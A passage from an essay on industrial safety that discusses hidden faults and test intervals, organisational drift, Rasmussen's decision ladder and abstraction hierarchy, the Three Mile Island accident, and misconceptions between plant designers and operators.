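| Interval between checks | One safeguard out of action | Two independent safeguards out together |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4 per cent | about 1 in 58,000 |
| Two years | 10 per cent | about 1 in 100 |

If a disturbance that needs at least one of the two safeguards occurs once a year, the plant has an accident about once in 58,000 years in the first row and about once in 100 years in the second, with identical equipment. To match the first row while still checking every two years, the company would need safeguards that fail 24 times less often, once in 240 years. If staff check both safeguards on the same day, the chance that both have failed is about a third higher than the table shows, because both have gone unchecked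 for longest at the same time.

Rasmussen noted in his 1968 report that if a fault does not reveal itself, its total duration matters more than its frequency. He later applied this principle to people. In *Critical Issues*, he wrote that drivers survive the Paris rush hour because they see the effect of a mistake at once and correct it. A technician who leaves a valve shut on a standby pump sees no such effect. Rasmussen expected companies to gain more by finding such errors sooner than by trying to make them rarer, and the calculation supports him for any fault that staff can find by looking.

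The safeguards are at their most reliable immediately after a successful commissioning test, when both are known to work and the chance of losing both is practically nil. But the relevant figure is the average chance over the following decades, which depends on a programme of checks that has hardly begun at that point.

Frequent checks can also reduce safety. If each check takes the safeguard out of service for two hours, monthly checks make it unavailable for an extra 0.3 per cent of the time, or about 0.7 per cent in total. Weekly checks would nearly eliminate hidden faults but would raise the total to about 1.3 per cent. Staff also make mistakes during such work, as the reactor accidents in the 1969 review showed.

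The calculation shows that the plant's safety depends on work done after handover, and that neglecting this work has no visible effect for a long time. It does not by itself show that design continues after handover, since a designer can specify monthly checks and staff can carry them out. Defence in depth still helps, because even with checks only every two years, the pair of safeguards is a tenth as likely to be out of action as one alone.

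### Drift under cost pressure

Companies have reasons to neglect that work, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that they do so gradually and without deciding to. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Because conditions vary from day to day, people constantly try small changes in how they work and keep the ones that save money or trouble. Over time their practice moves towards the limit of what is safe, and when there are several safeguards, nobody sees how near the limit is.

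Three changes to the heated vessel show how this could happen. A production manager finds that the process runs faster at 93 °C and raises the setpoint. The alarm at 94 °C now sounds every day, so an engineer moves it to 97 °C. A maintenance planner sees that the shutdown has passed every monthly test and extends the test interval to two years. Each change has a sensible reason, but together they have left one degree between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. If the shutdown suffers hidden failures at the rate used above, it is now out of action 10 per cent of the time. The planner might have kept the monthly test if the production manager had mentioned the new setpoint.

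Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes includes equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, different berth designs at Calais and Zeebrugge, and time pressure on the crew. Different departments and companies were responsible for these, and each was trying to keep its own costs down. None could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin. He read the court reports on the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal and on the Chernobyl reactor in the same way, as descriptions of organisations moving steadily towards an accident rather than of independent errors that happened to coincide.

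The pattern is plausible, but one weakness in the evidence is that all four cases ended in disaster. Like the 1969 review, the sample leaves out successes, such as companies that drifted some way and then corrected themselves, or whose cost-cutting happened to make a plant simpler and safer. Nearly every company is trying to save money at any given time, so investigators can find cost pressure before almost any accident. Rasmussen also claimed that if an extra safeguard had blocked the immediate cause, something else would very likely have set off the accident later. That may be true, but nobody can check it against what happened.

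Better discipline would probably not have kept the alarm at the designer's setting of 94 °C. Rasmussen's answer to the objection that drift is disobedience was that people cannot do their work by following every rule to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction usually considers one task in isolation, while staff have several in hand at once and face local conditions that the writer did not know about. Civil servants can even bring their offices to a halt without going on strike by working strictly to rule. Rasmussen expected people to keep adapting whatever managers ordered, and he thought their adaptation would often use up a wider safety margin. He preferred to show people where the limits are and let them practise working near them.

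Safety staff are in a weak position because their success produces no visible results. Rasmussen predicted that a separate safety department would therefore be the first to suffer when money was short. Steady production is a necessary but not sufficient sign of safety, though managers may treat it as proof. A badly maintained plant tends to stop more often, but a standby pump can fail without interrupting production.

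The same pressure may affect the commissioning test itself. Ayres and colleagues surveyed 335 people in engineering, including 81 commissioning engineers. Among the commissioning engineers, 93.8 per cent said they had gone ahead with incomplete documentation, and 65.4 per cent reported pressure to carry out tasks in the wrong order. Ayres and colleagues attribute this to construction running late while the handover date stays fixed, which leads teams to shorten tests and leave temporary bypasses in place. The commissioning staff then leave for other projects, taking their knowledge of what they skipped. The figures are self-reported, the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the results do not show how many of the plants later had trouble. They do suggest that a signed test certificate sometimes covers less than its reader would assume.

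### An operator finishes the design for one event

Untested events, lapsed assumptions and hidden faults leave engineers with plenty to do after handover. Rasmussen and Goodstein went further and assigned some of the design work to the operator, whom they described as the designer's representative on the spot. When a disturbance occurs that the designer prepared no response for, they wrote, the operator's task is "a completion of the system design" for that situation.

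Suppose that the liquid in the heated vessel gives off heat once it is hot, and that the cooling coil is blocked. At 98 °C the shutdown cuts off the steam and the feed and opens the cooling fully, as specified, but the temperature keeps rising. The operator could restart the feed, which is cold, and drain hot liquid through the product valve. This plan requires the operator to decide that cooling now matters more than production, that the vessel needs a flow of something cold, and that the feed pump can supply it. The designer made the same sorts of decision when choosing what the vessel was for, which functions it needed and which equipment would perform them, but the operator's plan gives the pump a cooling function that was not in the specification.

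Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that milder versions of this were common. A designer may sort accidents into types, such as large and small pipe breaks, and write a plan for each. Real breaks vary more than the types do, and the pump named in the plan may be dismantled for repair. The operator then has to adapt the plan to the plant's actual condition.

An engineer could reasonably object to calling an operator's improvisation design. Designers work for months, calculate the consequences, submit their drawings to colleagues and keep a record, whereas an operator with a hot vessel has a few minutes and nobody to check the idea. The plan above will make matters much worse if cold feed adds fuel to the reaction. Calling improvisation design may make it seem more trustworthy than it is, and may tempt designers to leave difficult cases to "the representative on site".

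The objection is right that an operator makes these choices by a worse process than a designer would. But the operator is still designing, because he or she is choosing goals, functions and equipment that the existing design does not specify. A designer who proposed to cool the vessel with feed would look up how the feed reacts and find out why the shutdown cuts it off. An operator can do that only if someone has kept a record of the reasons for the design.

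The claim does not apply where automatic protection is enough, or where events move too fast for people to intervene, as in the Iberian blackout. An operator who improvises also completes the design only for that event. Unless engineers study the improvisation afterwards and change the plant or its procedures, the next crew will face the same gap in the design.

### Safety rules for the whole life of a plant

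Industry can answer that it accepted most of this long ago. The baseline data that the IAEA asks for at commissioning would be useless if the plant never changed. IEC 61511 covers a safety system from the first hazard analysis through operation and modification to its removal. It requires periodic tests to find hidden failures and a review before each modification. Nuclear regulators in many countries require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, in which the operating company compares the whole plant with current standards and knowledge. Nuclear operating companies are also expected to maintain a design authority, a group of engineers responsible for the design and for knowledge of it as long as the plant exists.

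This is a strong reply. Regular tests shorten the time that faults stay hidden. Controlling modifications should stop the manager, the engineer and the planner from changing the vessel without each other's knowledge. A periodic review can catch drift and outdated assumptions. A company that does all this well no longer treats the commissioning test as the end of design, and so has largely accepted Rasmussen's argument on that point.

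Each of these measures has gaps. Control of modifications works only when people recognise a change as a modification. The new trading intervals on Spain's electricity market, for example, did not look like a change to the grid's equipment. A fault stays hidden for five years on average if only a ten-yearly review would discover it. It is easier for inspectors to confirm that a company holds its reviews and tests than to judge whether the reviewers asked the right questions.

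Regulation also has limits. Rasmussen reported that American authorities typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, by which time the technology had changed. The United States therefore relied increasingly on a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. This duty adapts to changes in a plant better than detailed rules do, because the company has to work out for itself what safety requires. But it covers only recognised hazards, and an unforeseen situation may involve one that nobody has recognised.

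The remaining disagreement is about who continues the design and how quickly. Life-cycle rules assign the work to engineers who have time to calculate and colleagues to review the result, which suits a new setpoint or a worn valve. When the cooling coil blocks at night, the operator can telephone the design authority, and some companies keep technical advisers on call. But the advisers will first ask what state the vessel is in, and until they understand the answer, the operator has to decide whether to leave the feed off or turn it on.

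## How operators decide when no rule fits

The operator with the hot vessel and the blocked cooling coil has to get from noticing the rising temperature to taking an action. The decision ladder is a diagram of the mental steps in between. Rasmussen (1974) developed it in *The human data processor as a system component* from recordings and observations of a power plant's start-up, and from a cruder model he had based on accident records. He took the basic steps to be those a novice would have to go through, and described the work of trained people as leaps within that sequence.

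### The decision ladder

| Step | Question | The vessel with a blocked coil |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | | The alarm sounds and the shutdown acts |
| Observation | What is going on? | 101 °C and rising, steam off, cooling valve open |
| Identification of the state | What lies behind it? | The liquid is producing heat and the coil is not removing it |
| Judgement of consequences | What is the effect? | The vessel will soon boil over |
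| Choice of target state | Which goal, and which plant state meets it? | Safety before output: liquid below 90 °C |
| Planning | Which change is needed, and how is it made? | Replace hot liquid with cold, using the feed pump and the product valve |
| Execution | | Start the pump, open the valve, watch the temperature |

Each step produces what Rasmussen called a state of knowledge, such as a set of readings or a name for the plant's condition, and the next step starts from there. The analysis steps go up one side of the ladder and the planning steps go down the other.

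Rasmussen thought that how operators identify faults in real work was very poorly understood. An operator may match the readings to a remembered pattern, follow the abnormal readings along the pipes, reason from cause to effect, or guess and then look for a reading that would confirm the guess. All of these take time, so an operator can protect a plant only against faults whose consequences are delayed.

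Judging the consequences can be hard even when the state is clear. One plant state may affect output, the risk of damage and other work in progress, and the best response for one may be bad for another. Draining the vessel, for instance, loses the batch. The operator then has to work out what the company expects on cost and risk. Rasmussen placed this step at the top of his decision ladder and thought that trained operators reached it only in very unusual situations.

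### Shortcuts

Most of the time trained operators skip much of the ladder. An operator who has dealt with scale on the heating coil a dozen times sees the steam valve wide open and books a cleaning, without weighing goals or comparing plans. Sometimes an operator starts without an alarm. Rasmussen described a "process feel" by which experienced operators know when something is due. It comes from relay clicks and the noise of the recorders as well as instrument readings. His control room records suggested that highly trained operators used the panel to confirm or reject a guess they already had about the state of the plant, and hardly read instruments in the ordinary sense.

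These habits let one person do several jobs at once, which conscious reasoning is too slow to allow. They usually lead to the right answer, because most disturbances resemble earlier ones, but they also make attention selective. An operator who is checking a guess may not notice an unrelated reading, and one who strongly expects a certain event may respond to the alarm without looking at anything else. Rasmussen added in 1976 that intuitive judgements may rest on how typical a condition looks, which is a poor guide to how likely it is.

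In Rasmussen's account, people stop taking shortcuts and reason consciously only when they recognise that something is ambiguous. If nothing seems doubtful, they either accept their conclusion and stop or skip ahead to an action. So the ladder will not help an operator who is confidently wrong, at least until a later reading makes them doubt their conclusion.

### Signals, signs and symbols

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen sorted behaviour into three levels by how a person represents the regularities of the environment. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that runs without conscious control, such as handwriting or turning a familiar valve wheel. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule for a recognised situation. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a written instruction or earlier problem-solving. Knowledge-based behaviour, needed when no stored rule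 applies, is reasoning from a mental model of how the plant works. The person sets an explicit goal, thinks of possible plans and predicts what each would do.

A person uses information differently at each level, and a single instrument can supply all three kinds. When an operator controls the vessel's outlet by hand to keep the level near two metres, the moving needle is a signal, a continuous quantity that guides the hand. If the needle stands at 2.3 metres and the practice on the shift is to open the outlet further at that point, the reading is a sign, which triggers a rule. When an operator treats the reading as a volume of liquid and checks it against the flows, as in the case of the stuck float, it is a symbol. Rasmussen stressed that the difference generally depends on the person's intentions and expectations, not on the form of the display.

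Operators can use signs to select or modify a rule, but not to predict how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. A rule also reflects what worked before, often with no stated purpose. An operator who knows only that 2.3 metres means "open the outlet" cannot tell from the rule when it no longer holds.

### Why a familiar sign is hard to give up

Rasmussen borrowed an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande was mapping the stars, and on the second of two nights he found that one of them had moved, which a star should not do. He crossed out his first observation and put a question mark beside the second. The object was the planet Neptune, which nobody identified for another half century. Rasmussen thought Lalande was collecting positions by a fixed routine rather than studying a physical system, and so never seriously considered that both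 readings might be right, which would have led him to measure again.

Lalande's inference was reasonable, since observing errors are far more common than new planets. Operators who distrust a strange reading are usually right for the same reason, and each success strengthens the habit. But a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. A rule that has worked 100 times in a row could still fail about 3 times in 100, by the arithmetic used earlier for accident-free years, and an operator who has never seen it fail has no experience of what a failure looks like.

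Reasoning also takes effort, and operators often begin it only after they have given up looking for a rule. When a situation resembles a known one, they get an answer from the familiar sign at once, but they may need several readings and some physics to understand the evidence that contradicts it.

### What technicians and operators said aloud

Risø's evidence for this picture comes largely from tape recordings of people thinking aloud at work. In 1969 Rasmussen described thirty preliminary cases in which electronics technicians looked for faults in oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers, which sort and count electrical pulses. The technicians were known as good troubleshooters and had used the instruments, but they did not specialise in repairing them. The instrument's screen often showed a good deal about the fault. Even when technicians mentioned these clues on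 the tape, they typically used them only to decide which part of the instrument to open. They then went through a standard sequence, replacing vacuum tubes and comparing voltages with normal values, and seldom reasoned about how the circuit worked. Rasmussen had set up some cases with an obvious short cut to the fault, but the technicians still found the fault by their standard methods.

Rasmussen and his colleague A. Jensen later analysed 40 such recordings in detail. According to Rasmussen's 1976 summary, technicians in normal workshop conditions made a rapid stream of simple judgements, one reading at a time. When information was hard to get, for example because a measurement was unpleasant or risky to take, technicians doing the same sort of task reasoned carefully about how the instrument worked. He concluded that the technicians did not consciously choose their routines, but linked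 familiar ones together in whatever way took the least effort.

This is good evidence that skilled people stick to routines. It also casts some doubt on the claim that operators need the designer's knowledge, because the technicians did well with so little theory. But their job was easier than an operator's. A technician can put a probe almost anywhere in an oscilloscope and swap a suspect part, while an operator sees only the measurements the designer chose to display. Technicians are also under less time pressure, because a faulty television can wait. Rasmussen cautioned that troubleshooters and plant operators have different goals.

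Recordings of plant operators were much less informative. During start-ups of thermal power stations, operators worked on several tasks at once and mostly announced conclusions, such as that the boiler was ready. They rarely quoted instrument readings and hardly mentioned planning. They gave more detail only when an unfamiliar job came up, which didn't happen often enough to provide sufficient material, so Rasmussen turned to the technicians instead.

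Rasmussen and Lind admitted that the recordings "did not reveal much of the human information processes". The recordings did supply a set of typical conclusions, which the researchers arranged in a rational order. For the three levels of behaviour, they relied mainly on reports of human error, because they held that the workings of a well-adapted skill become visible only when it breaks down. They called the ladder a framework for mapping possible decisions, not a model of human performance. The order of its steps is therefore partly an assumption about what a novice would have to do, which the recordings cannot confirm.

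Someone at the 1976 presentation asked whether talking aloud disturbs the work. Rasmussen knew of no study showing that it doesn't. In his experience, the technicians' methods were hard to disturb. After about 30 recordings, the researchers discussed possible improvements with the technicians, and later recordings showed no significant change. He thought that a skilled person stops talking when it gets in the way. If so, the recordings may well contain the least talk at the hardest moments, which this argument is about.

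### Three Mile Island

The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a much better-documented case of operators without a suitable rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny both investigated it.

In this type of reactor, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the core. A cushion of steam at the top of a tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady, and operators used the tank's water level to judge whether the whole system was full. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened as intended, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through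 it for more than two hours. Later inspection showed that about half the core had melted.

Activation succeeded, since more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes and the crew knew something was wrong. But so many alarms at once gave them little help in finding out what it was.

The crew's trouble started with observation. A light on the panel showed whether the control system was commanding the relief valve to open, but the crew took it to show the valve's position, so when the command ended they believed the valve was shut. They could have discovered the mistake from other instruments. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had apparently been leaking for some time and the crew attributed the heat to the leak. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main ones.

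The operators' decisive error was misidentifying the state of the plant. Pressure was falling while the level in the pressuriser rose. Water at 300 °C is liquid at the system's normal pressure but boils when the pressure drops to about 86 atmospheres. As the water boiled, steam elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the tank looked full while the system was emptying. No instrument measured the water level around the core. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, told Congress that he had read the high level as too much water in the system. In testimony that Rasmussen quoted, he explained that he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designer had anticipated. He said that few of the measurements were "direct indications of what is going on in the system".

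This mistake affected the later steps. The crew did not see that the core might be left uncovered, so they misjudged the consequences. They chose a pressuriser with room for steam as their target state, because their training had stressed the danger of filling it completely. Emergency cooling pumps had started automatically, and within about five minutes the crew stopped one and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. They carried out these steps correctly, and the response would have been sensible if the system had been overfilled.

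Planning shows the pull of rules most clearly. Another operator, Craig Faust, testified that the crew had several procedures in mind and were trying to find the proper one to follow. It did not exist: "It has not been written, in fact." Rasmussen used this to show how hard it is to abandon the search for a rule. (The industry rewrote its emergency procedures after the accident.)

The two men were explaining themselves to Congress after a disaster and had an obvious interest in blaming the instruments and procedures, but an earlier incident supports them. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor suffered no serious damage because it had been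 running at low power. Since two separate crews misread a gauge in the same way, a defect in one crew is an unlikely explanation. The manufacturer could have known about the problem from Davis-Besse, and one of its engineers did warn about it internally. Nobody passed the warning on to the crew at Three Mile Island in time, so for them the situation was still unplanned.

### Objections

Frederick's reading of the gauge also shows how hard it is to tell the levels apart. On Rasmussen's interpretation, he was following the rule that a high level calls for less flow. But "too much water" describes a physical quantity, so he may instead have been reasoning from a mistaken mental model. Either would have led to the same action, but they need different remedies. Someone following a rule that doesn't fit needs a prompt to stop and think, whereas someone with a mistaken model needs to learn how water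 behaves when a system loses pressure through the top of the pressuriser. Rasmussen conceded that even the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is indistinct and shifts with a person's training and attention.

Classifying records after the event doesn't settle such cases. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) describes how analysts should get from raw material to general conclusions. They put the records in chronological order, translate the operators' own words into the terms of a theory of decision-making, and look for patterns shared by many events. One test the paper proposes for a pattern is whether an actual case fits it, but the categories are so broad that almost any case would. A stricter test would be to have several analysts sort the same records separately and count how often they agree.

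Hollnagel and colleagues pointed out that researchers cannot film a real plant event because they do not know beforehand when or what to record. In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the fault, so researchers can film the session, replay it to the operators and ask what they were thinking. The evidence on how operators decide is therefore stronger for staged events than for unexpected ones.

Another criticism is that the ladder describes how one person thinks, but a crew runs the plant. At Three Mile Island, several people were watching different instruments and talking to one another. The operators took more than two hours to stop the leak by shutting a backup valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just come on duty and had not been working from the crew's explanation all night. Rasmussen and Lind allowed for dividing the steps of a decision among the designer, the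 operator and a computer, and one could also divide them among several operators. That would show who did what, but it would not explain why a crew settles on one account of events or whether a junior member feels able to dispute it.

The most serious challenge is that good decisions may not need these steps. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In about four-fifths of the decisions they studied, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a suitable action straight away. Commanders seldom compared options. If they had doubts about an action, they imagined carrying it out, and adopted it if they foresaw no problem. Klein concluded that this is how experts make good decisions under pressure, and that training people to list and weigh alternatives may slow them down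 for no benefit.

Much of this is compatible with the ladder, since recognition is one of its shortcuts and Rasmussen regarded shortcuts as normal. Klein's evidence has the same weakness as the recordings, because commanders who describe a decision afterwards may leave out reasoning they have forgotten. The two differ mainly over what people should do when their first interpretation looks right. Klein would generally trust an expert's recognition. Rasmussen worried that it could mislead people, as it did the crew at Three Mile Island, who acted quickly on what looked like a familiar type of situation.

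In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a long-standing sceptic about expert intuition, agreed that such intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the person has had enough practice with feedback to learn its patterns. Fire commanders get this practice because they attend many fires and see the results of their orders, but a reactor operator may never meet a real loss of cooling water, and no operator can have practised for a condition that nobody foresaw. Recognition should therefore serve operators well in ordinary disturbances but badly in unforeseen ones, which call for some reasoning, though not necessarily in the ladder's order.

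Klein's commanders were already reasoning this way when they imagined an action before taking it, but what they imagined was only as accurate as the mental model it relied on. An operator who does not know how the cold feed reacts will expect it to cool the vessel, even if the reaction would heat it.

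## What designers know that operators need

An operator who wants to cool the hot vessel with cold feed has to know how the feed reacts, how fast the pump delivers it, why the shutdown stopped the pump, and whether the company would rather lose the batch or risk the vessel. The designer had to settle most of these points before construction, but only some of the answers reach the control room. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a plant at five levels from its purpose down to its physical form, helps predict which ones operators won't receive.

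### One vessel at five levels

| Level | What it covers | The heated vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Production targets and limits on risk | Deliver product at 90 °C without a spill or a burst vessel |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Liquid in matches liquid out; heat in matches heat out |
| Generalised functions | Processes that different equipment could perform | Feeding, heating, cooling, draining, control of level and temperature |
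| Physical functions | What each piece of equipment does, and its limits | The pump's flow at a given pressure, the heat output of the steam coil |
| Physical form | Shape, material and position | Where the coils, the float and the valves are, and how the pipes run |

Rasmussen and Goodstein matched the levels to kinds of engineering information. A pump's performance chart describes a physical function. Steam tables and heat-transfer data describe generalised functions, and limits on dangerous releases belong to the functional purpose.

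The questions "why" and "how" connect the levels. The reason the vessel needs cooling is one level up, where heat has to leave as fast as it arrives, or the temperature will climb. The way the plant cools the vessel, by running cold water through a coil, is one level down.

Several pieces of equipment can usually serve the same function, and one piece can serve several functions. An operator who thinks of the feed pump only as a way to supply material will not consider using it for cooling when the cooling coil blocks. If the operator instead thinks about the problem at a higher level, as "the vessel has lost its cooling" rather than "the coil has failed", and then looks for any equipment that could cool the vessel, they may find the pump.

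In an emergency, Rasmussen and Goodstein generally recommend that operators start with the plant as a whole and work down to its parts. If the vessel is overheating, the operator should first consider whether the plant has to move to a safer state, then which equipment could restore the lost function, and only then what blocked the coil. During start-up, staff work in the opposite direction. They have to get the pump, the valves and the level loop working together as a unit before they can connect it to anything larger.

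### Causes and reasons

If scale blocks the cooling coil, water stops flowing, the vessel loses its cooling, heat builds up, and the temperature passes the vessel's safe limit. Each step physically causes the next, and the explanation runs upward from a piece of equipment to the purpose of the plant. Rasmussen and Goodstein wrote that the causes of improper function always run in this direction, whereas the reasons for proper function run down from the purpose.

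The interlock on the steam valve keeps the valve shut whenever the liquid is below the heating coil. A technician can learn this from the wiring diagram, or by lowering the level and watching, but can't learn either way why the interlock is there. The designer may have wanted to keep the bare coil from overheating, to stop product residue from decomposing on hot metal, or merely to avoid wasting steam. The wiring would be the same in all three cases. Depending on the reason, bypassing the interlock for ten minutes could ruin the coil, cause an explosion or waste a little steam.

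Engineers can often recover lost information about what causes what in a plant by testing it, but the designers' reasons, once lost, may be impossible to recover. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that companies preserved causal information much better than reasons. Established methods of analysis produce causal information, which goes into manuals and system descriptions. The reasons for choosing one solution over another were typically implicit in engineering practice or rested on a designer's personal preference, and they seldom reached the operators. Operating companies often had trouble getting answers from suppliers about the design basis, and someone typically had to search the minutes of old project meetings because the person who knew had moved to another job.

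*The Design Process and the Use of Computerized Tools* (Wahlstrom, Heinonen and colleagues, 1985), from a Nordic research project, describes how a designer turns requirements and earlier designs into intentions, and the intentions into a technical solution. Project files keep the requirements and the solution but usually leave out the intentions, so the reasons for the design are lost. Later engineers struggle to verify a change to the original design, so they often build an addition instead, and the plant gradually accumulates systems of exceptions.

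This matters less in small plants. Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted that where only frequent conditions matter, staff learn the reasons from experience because they repeatedly see the effects. An operator who has seen product scorch on a bare coil, for example, does not need to be told about it. The reasons are harder to learn this way for functions that rarely act, such as those that large plants have for rare accidents. Operators may also need this background when a procedure exists. Rasmussen and Goodstein cited studies in which information that was enough to carry out a procedure was typically not enough for people to notice their own mistakes and recover from them.

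### An interlock in the way

In the earlier example, the vessel is at 101 °C, its cooling coil is blocked, and its contents are giving off heat. The example can be extended with an interlock that, after a shutdown, blocks the feed pump until the liquid is below 90 °C. The operator wants to run the pump because the feed is cold, and could bypass the interlock with a key. To judge whether the bypass is safe, the operator needs at least the following.

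| What the operator has to know | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|
| The liquid is at 101 °C, no water is flowing in the coil, and the product valve works | State of the plant |
| The pump delivers 2,000 kg an hour of feed at 15 °C | How the plant works |
| How much heat a kilogram of feed gives off when it reacts | How the plant works |
| What danger the interlock guards against | Reason |
| Why it releases the pump at 90 °C and not at some other temperature | Reason |
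| Which other safeguards depend on the feed staying off | Reason |
| Whether saving the vessel comes before saving the batch | Decision criterion |
| How sure the operator must be, and at what reading to give up and stop the pump | Decision criterion |

One of these facts, the heat that the feed gives off when it reacts, determines whether pumping in feed cools or heats the vessel. Suppose that it takes 4 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of feed by one degree. Each kilogram then absorbs 4 × (101 − 15) = 344 kilojoules as it warms from 15 °C to the vessel's temperature of 101 °C. Pumping in feed therefore cools the vessel if the reaction gives off 200 kilojoules per kilogram of feed, but heats it if the reaction gives off 500. If the feed did not react at all, about 290 kg of it, or nine minutes of pumping, would cool 2,000 kg of liquid to 90 °C, ignoring the heat that the contents go on producing.

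The reaction may also lag behind the pumping. Cold feed would then lower the temperature for several minutes while unreacted material built up, and the plan would seem to be working.

An operator deciding whether to bypass an interlock on a vessel's feed needs to know why the designer fitted it. If the reason was that the feed reacts violently when hot, the operator should leave the interlock in place. If the designer only wanted to stop the vessel from overfilling while the product valve is shut after a shutdown, opening the valve removes the danger and the bypass is sensible. A manual might list the heat of reaction among hundreds of other facts, but an operator who knows the reason for the interlock will know to look it up.

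Operators need decision criteria, which rank one action above another, as well as the reasons why devices exist. The designer built some criteria into the equipment. For example, a shutdown that cuts off production at 98 °C puts protecting the vessel ahead of saving the batch. The operating company's policy has to supply the rest, and Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted to leave the choice between goals to operators who know that policy. Operators who know the reasons but not the criteria can be misled. The crew at Three Mile Island had learned a good reason for keeping steam space in the pressuriser, but nobody had impressed on them that an uncovered core is far worse than a full pressuriser.

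An explosion at a chemical plant followed a choice much like the one at the vessel. *Developing a Database to Alleviate the Presence of Mutual Misconceptions* (Das, Chung and colleagues, 2001) takes the case from a collection by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. A pump circulated glycerol through a reactor, a heat exchanger and a catalyst. Staff could add ethylene oxide only with the pump running and the temperature between 115 °C and 125 °C. Below that range nothing reacts, and above it the mixture might explode. One day the pressure rose, a sign that the ethylene oxide was not reacting. The operator blamed the temperature, raised the setting of the automatic trip and kept heating until the instrument read 200 °C. Then he realised that he had left a valve at the base of the reactor shut, so nothing had been circulating. He opened it. The unreacted ethylene oxide reached the heat exchanger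 and the catalyst, and the reaction burst the reactor and injured two people.

The operator had learned from the pressure reading that ethylene oxide was accumulating. If he had known the reason for the 125 °C limit, he might have seen that starting the reaction was now the most dangerous thing he could do. Instrument problems also contributed. The flow alarm that should have revealed the closed valve was out of order, and the pump, running against the closed valve, had become hot enough to affect the temperature sensor next to it.

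### What each side believes about the other

Das and colleagues also blamed the designer. In their analysis, the designer had expected that nobody would run the plant with broken instruments, and that an operator would heed every warning and diagnose the fault correctly. The operator, in turn, may have relied on the designer to make any really dangerous action impossible.

They found such misconceptions in 50 published case histories of accidents on ships, offshore platforms and process plants. For each case they asked why the accident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until they reached a decision that rested on a false belief. Operators, who in this work include managers and maintenance staff, typically knew the steps of a procedure without understanding how the parts of the system affected each other.

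Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Mutual misconceptions between designers and operators of hazardous installations* as research report RR054. The report covers designers' mistaken beliefs about operators and their working conditions, and the mistaken beliefs of operating and maintenance staff about designers, the design process and design intentions. HSE considers these misconceptions central to many accidents, and the report offers a simple process each group can use to test its own beliefs.

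HSE also funded a study of offshore installations. In *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*, Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003) analysed 59 incident reports from HSE's database, many about oil or gas leaks, and four reports on major accidents. They diagrammed the causes of each event and worked out what people must in effect have assumed for their actions to make sense. The three kinds of assumption were that the equipment was reasonably designed, that the organisation had suitable arrangements for the job, and that the people involved knew what they needed to know.

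The group about equipment has twelve types of assumption. One is that whatever is available is appropriate. A crew needed to connect a low-pressure line and used a high-pressure connection because it was the only one to hand. Another is that silence means all is well. A radio channel failed during a crane lift, and the crane operator missed three calls to stop. A third is that a part that fits either way round will work either way round. A blowout preventer is the device that seals a well in an emergency. A fitter installed part of one the wrong way round, and the preventer failed when the well blew out.

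A designer could prevent many of these errors, for example by making the part fit only one way, but this doesn't always work. *Distributed Cognition and Human Factors Failures in Operating and Design Processes* (2001), an earlier paper by Busby, Hughes and colleagues, mentions people who were so sure of how a component went in that they destroyed the features meant to stop them.

Two cases in that paper concern knowledge that nobody passed on. In one, engineers added a fitting to the main structure of an offshore platform after the design was complete. The addition invalidated the assumptions of the original stress analysis, but nobody noticed this or repeated the calculation. The platform later capsized. Busby and colleagues remarked that anyone who modifies a design has to infer its rationale, which is often obscure. The other case was an undersea explosion and fire in which a hose failed,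 probably after its useful life had ended. The designer had specified no service life, so staff had never replaced it.

Designers need the operators' knowledge just as much as operators need theirs. In the case of the hose, designers understand how rubber ages in general, but only the operators know how hot and how hard this hose has run. If the designer specifies five years, staff may stop inspecting the hose and wait until the five years are up. If the designer specifies nothing, they may put off inspections for more urgent work. Busby and colleagues found no foolproof answer.

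This evidence is limited because all three studies worked backwards from accident reports that other people had written for other purposes. Somebody who left a hatch open on a vessel that capsized may have believed the design could tolerate it, but may equally have forgotten to close it. Das and colleagues admitted that the case histories gave little evidence of what the operators were thinking. Busby and colleagues did not try to diagnose each accident definitively, and argued that an inference that could be true is useful for preventing the next one. This approach is fair for a checklist, but it does not measure how many accidents misconceptions cause. A related article, *In what ways are designers' and operators' reasonable-world assumptions not reasonable assumptions?* (2003), describes trials of a checklist tool of this kind with several organisations and a case study in which the tool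 contributed to a risk analysis.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

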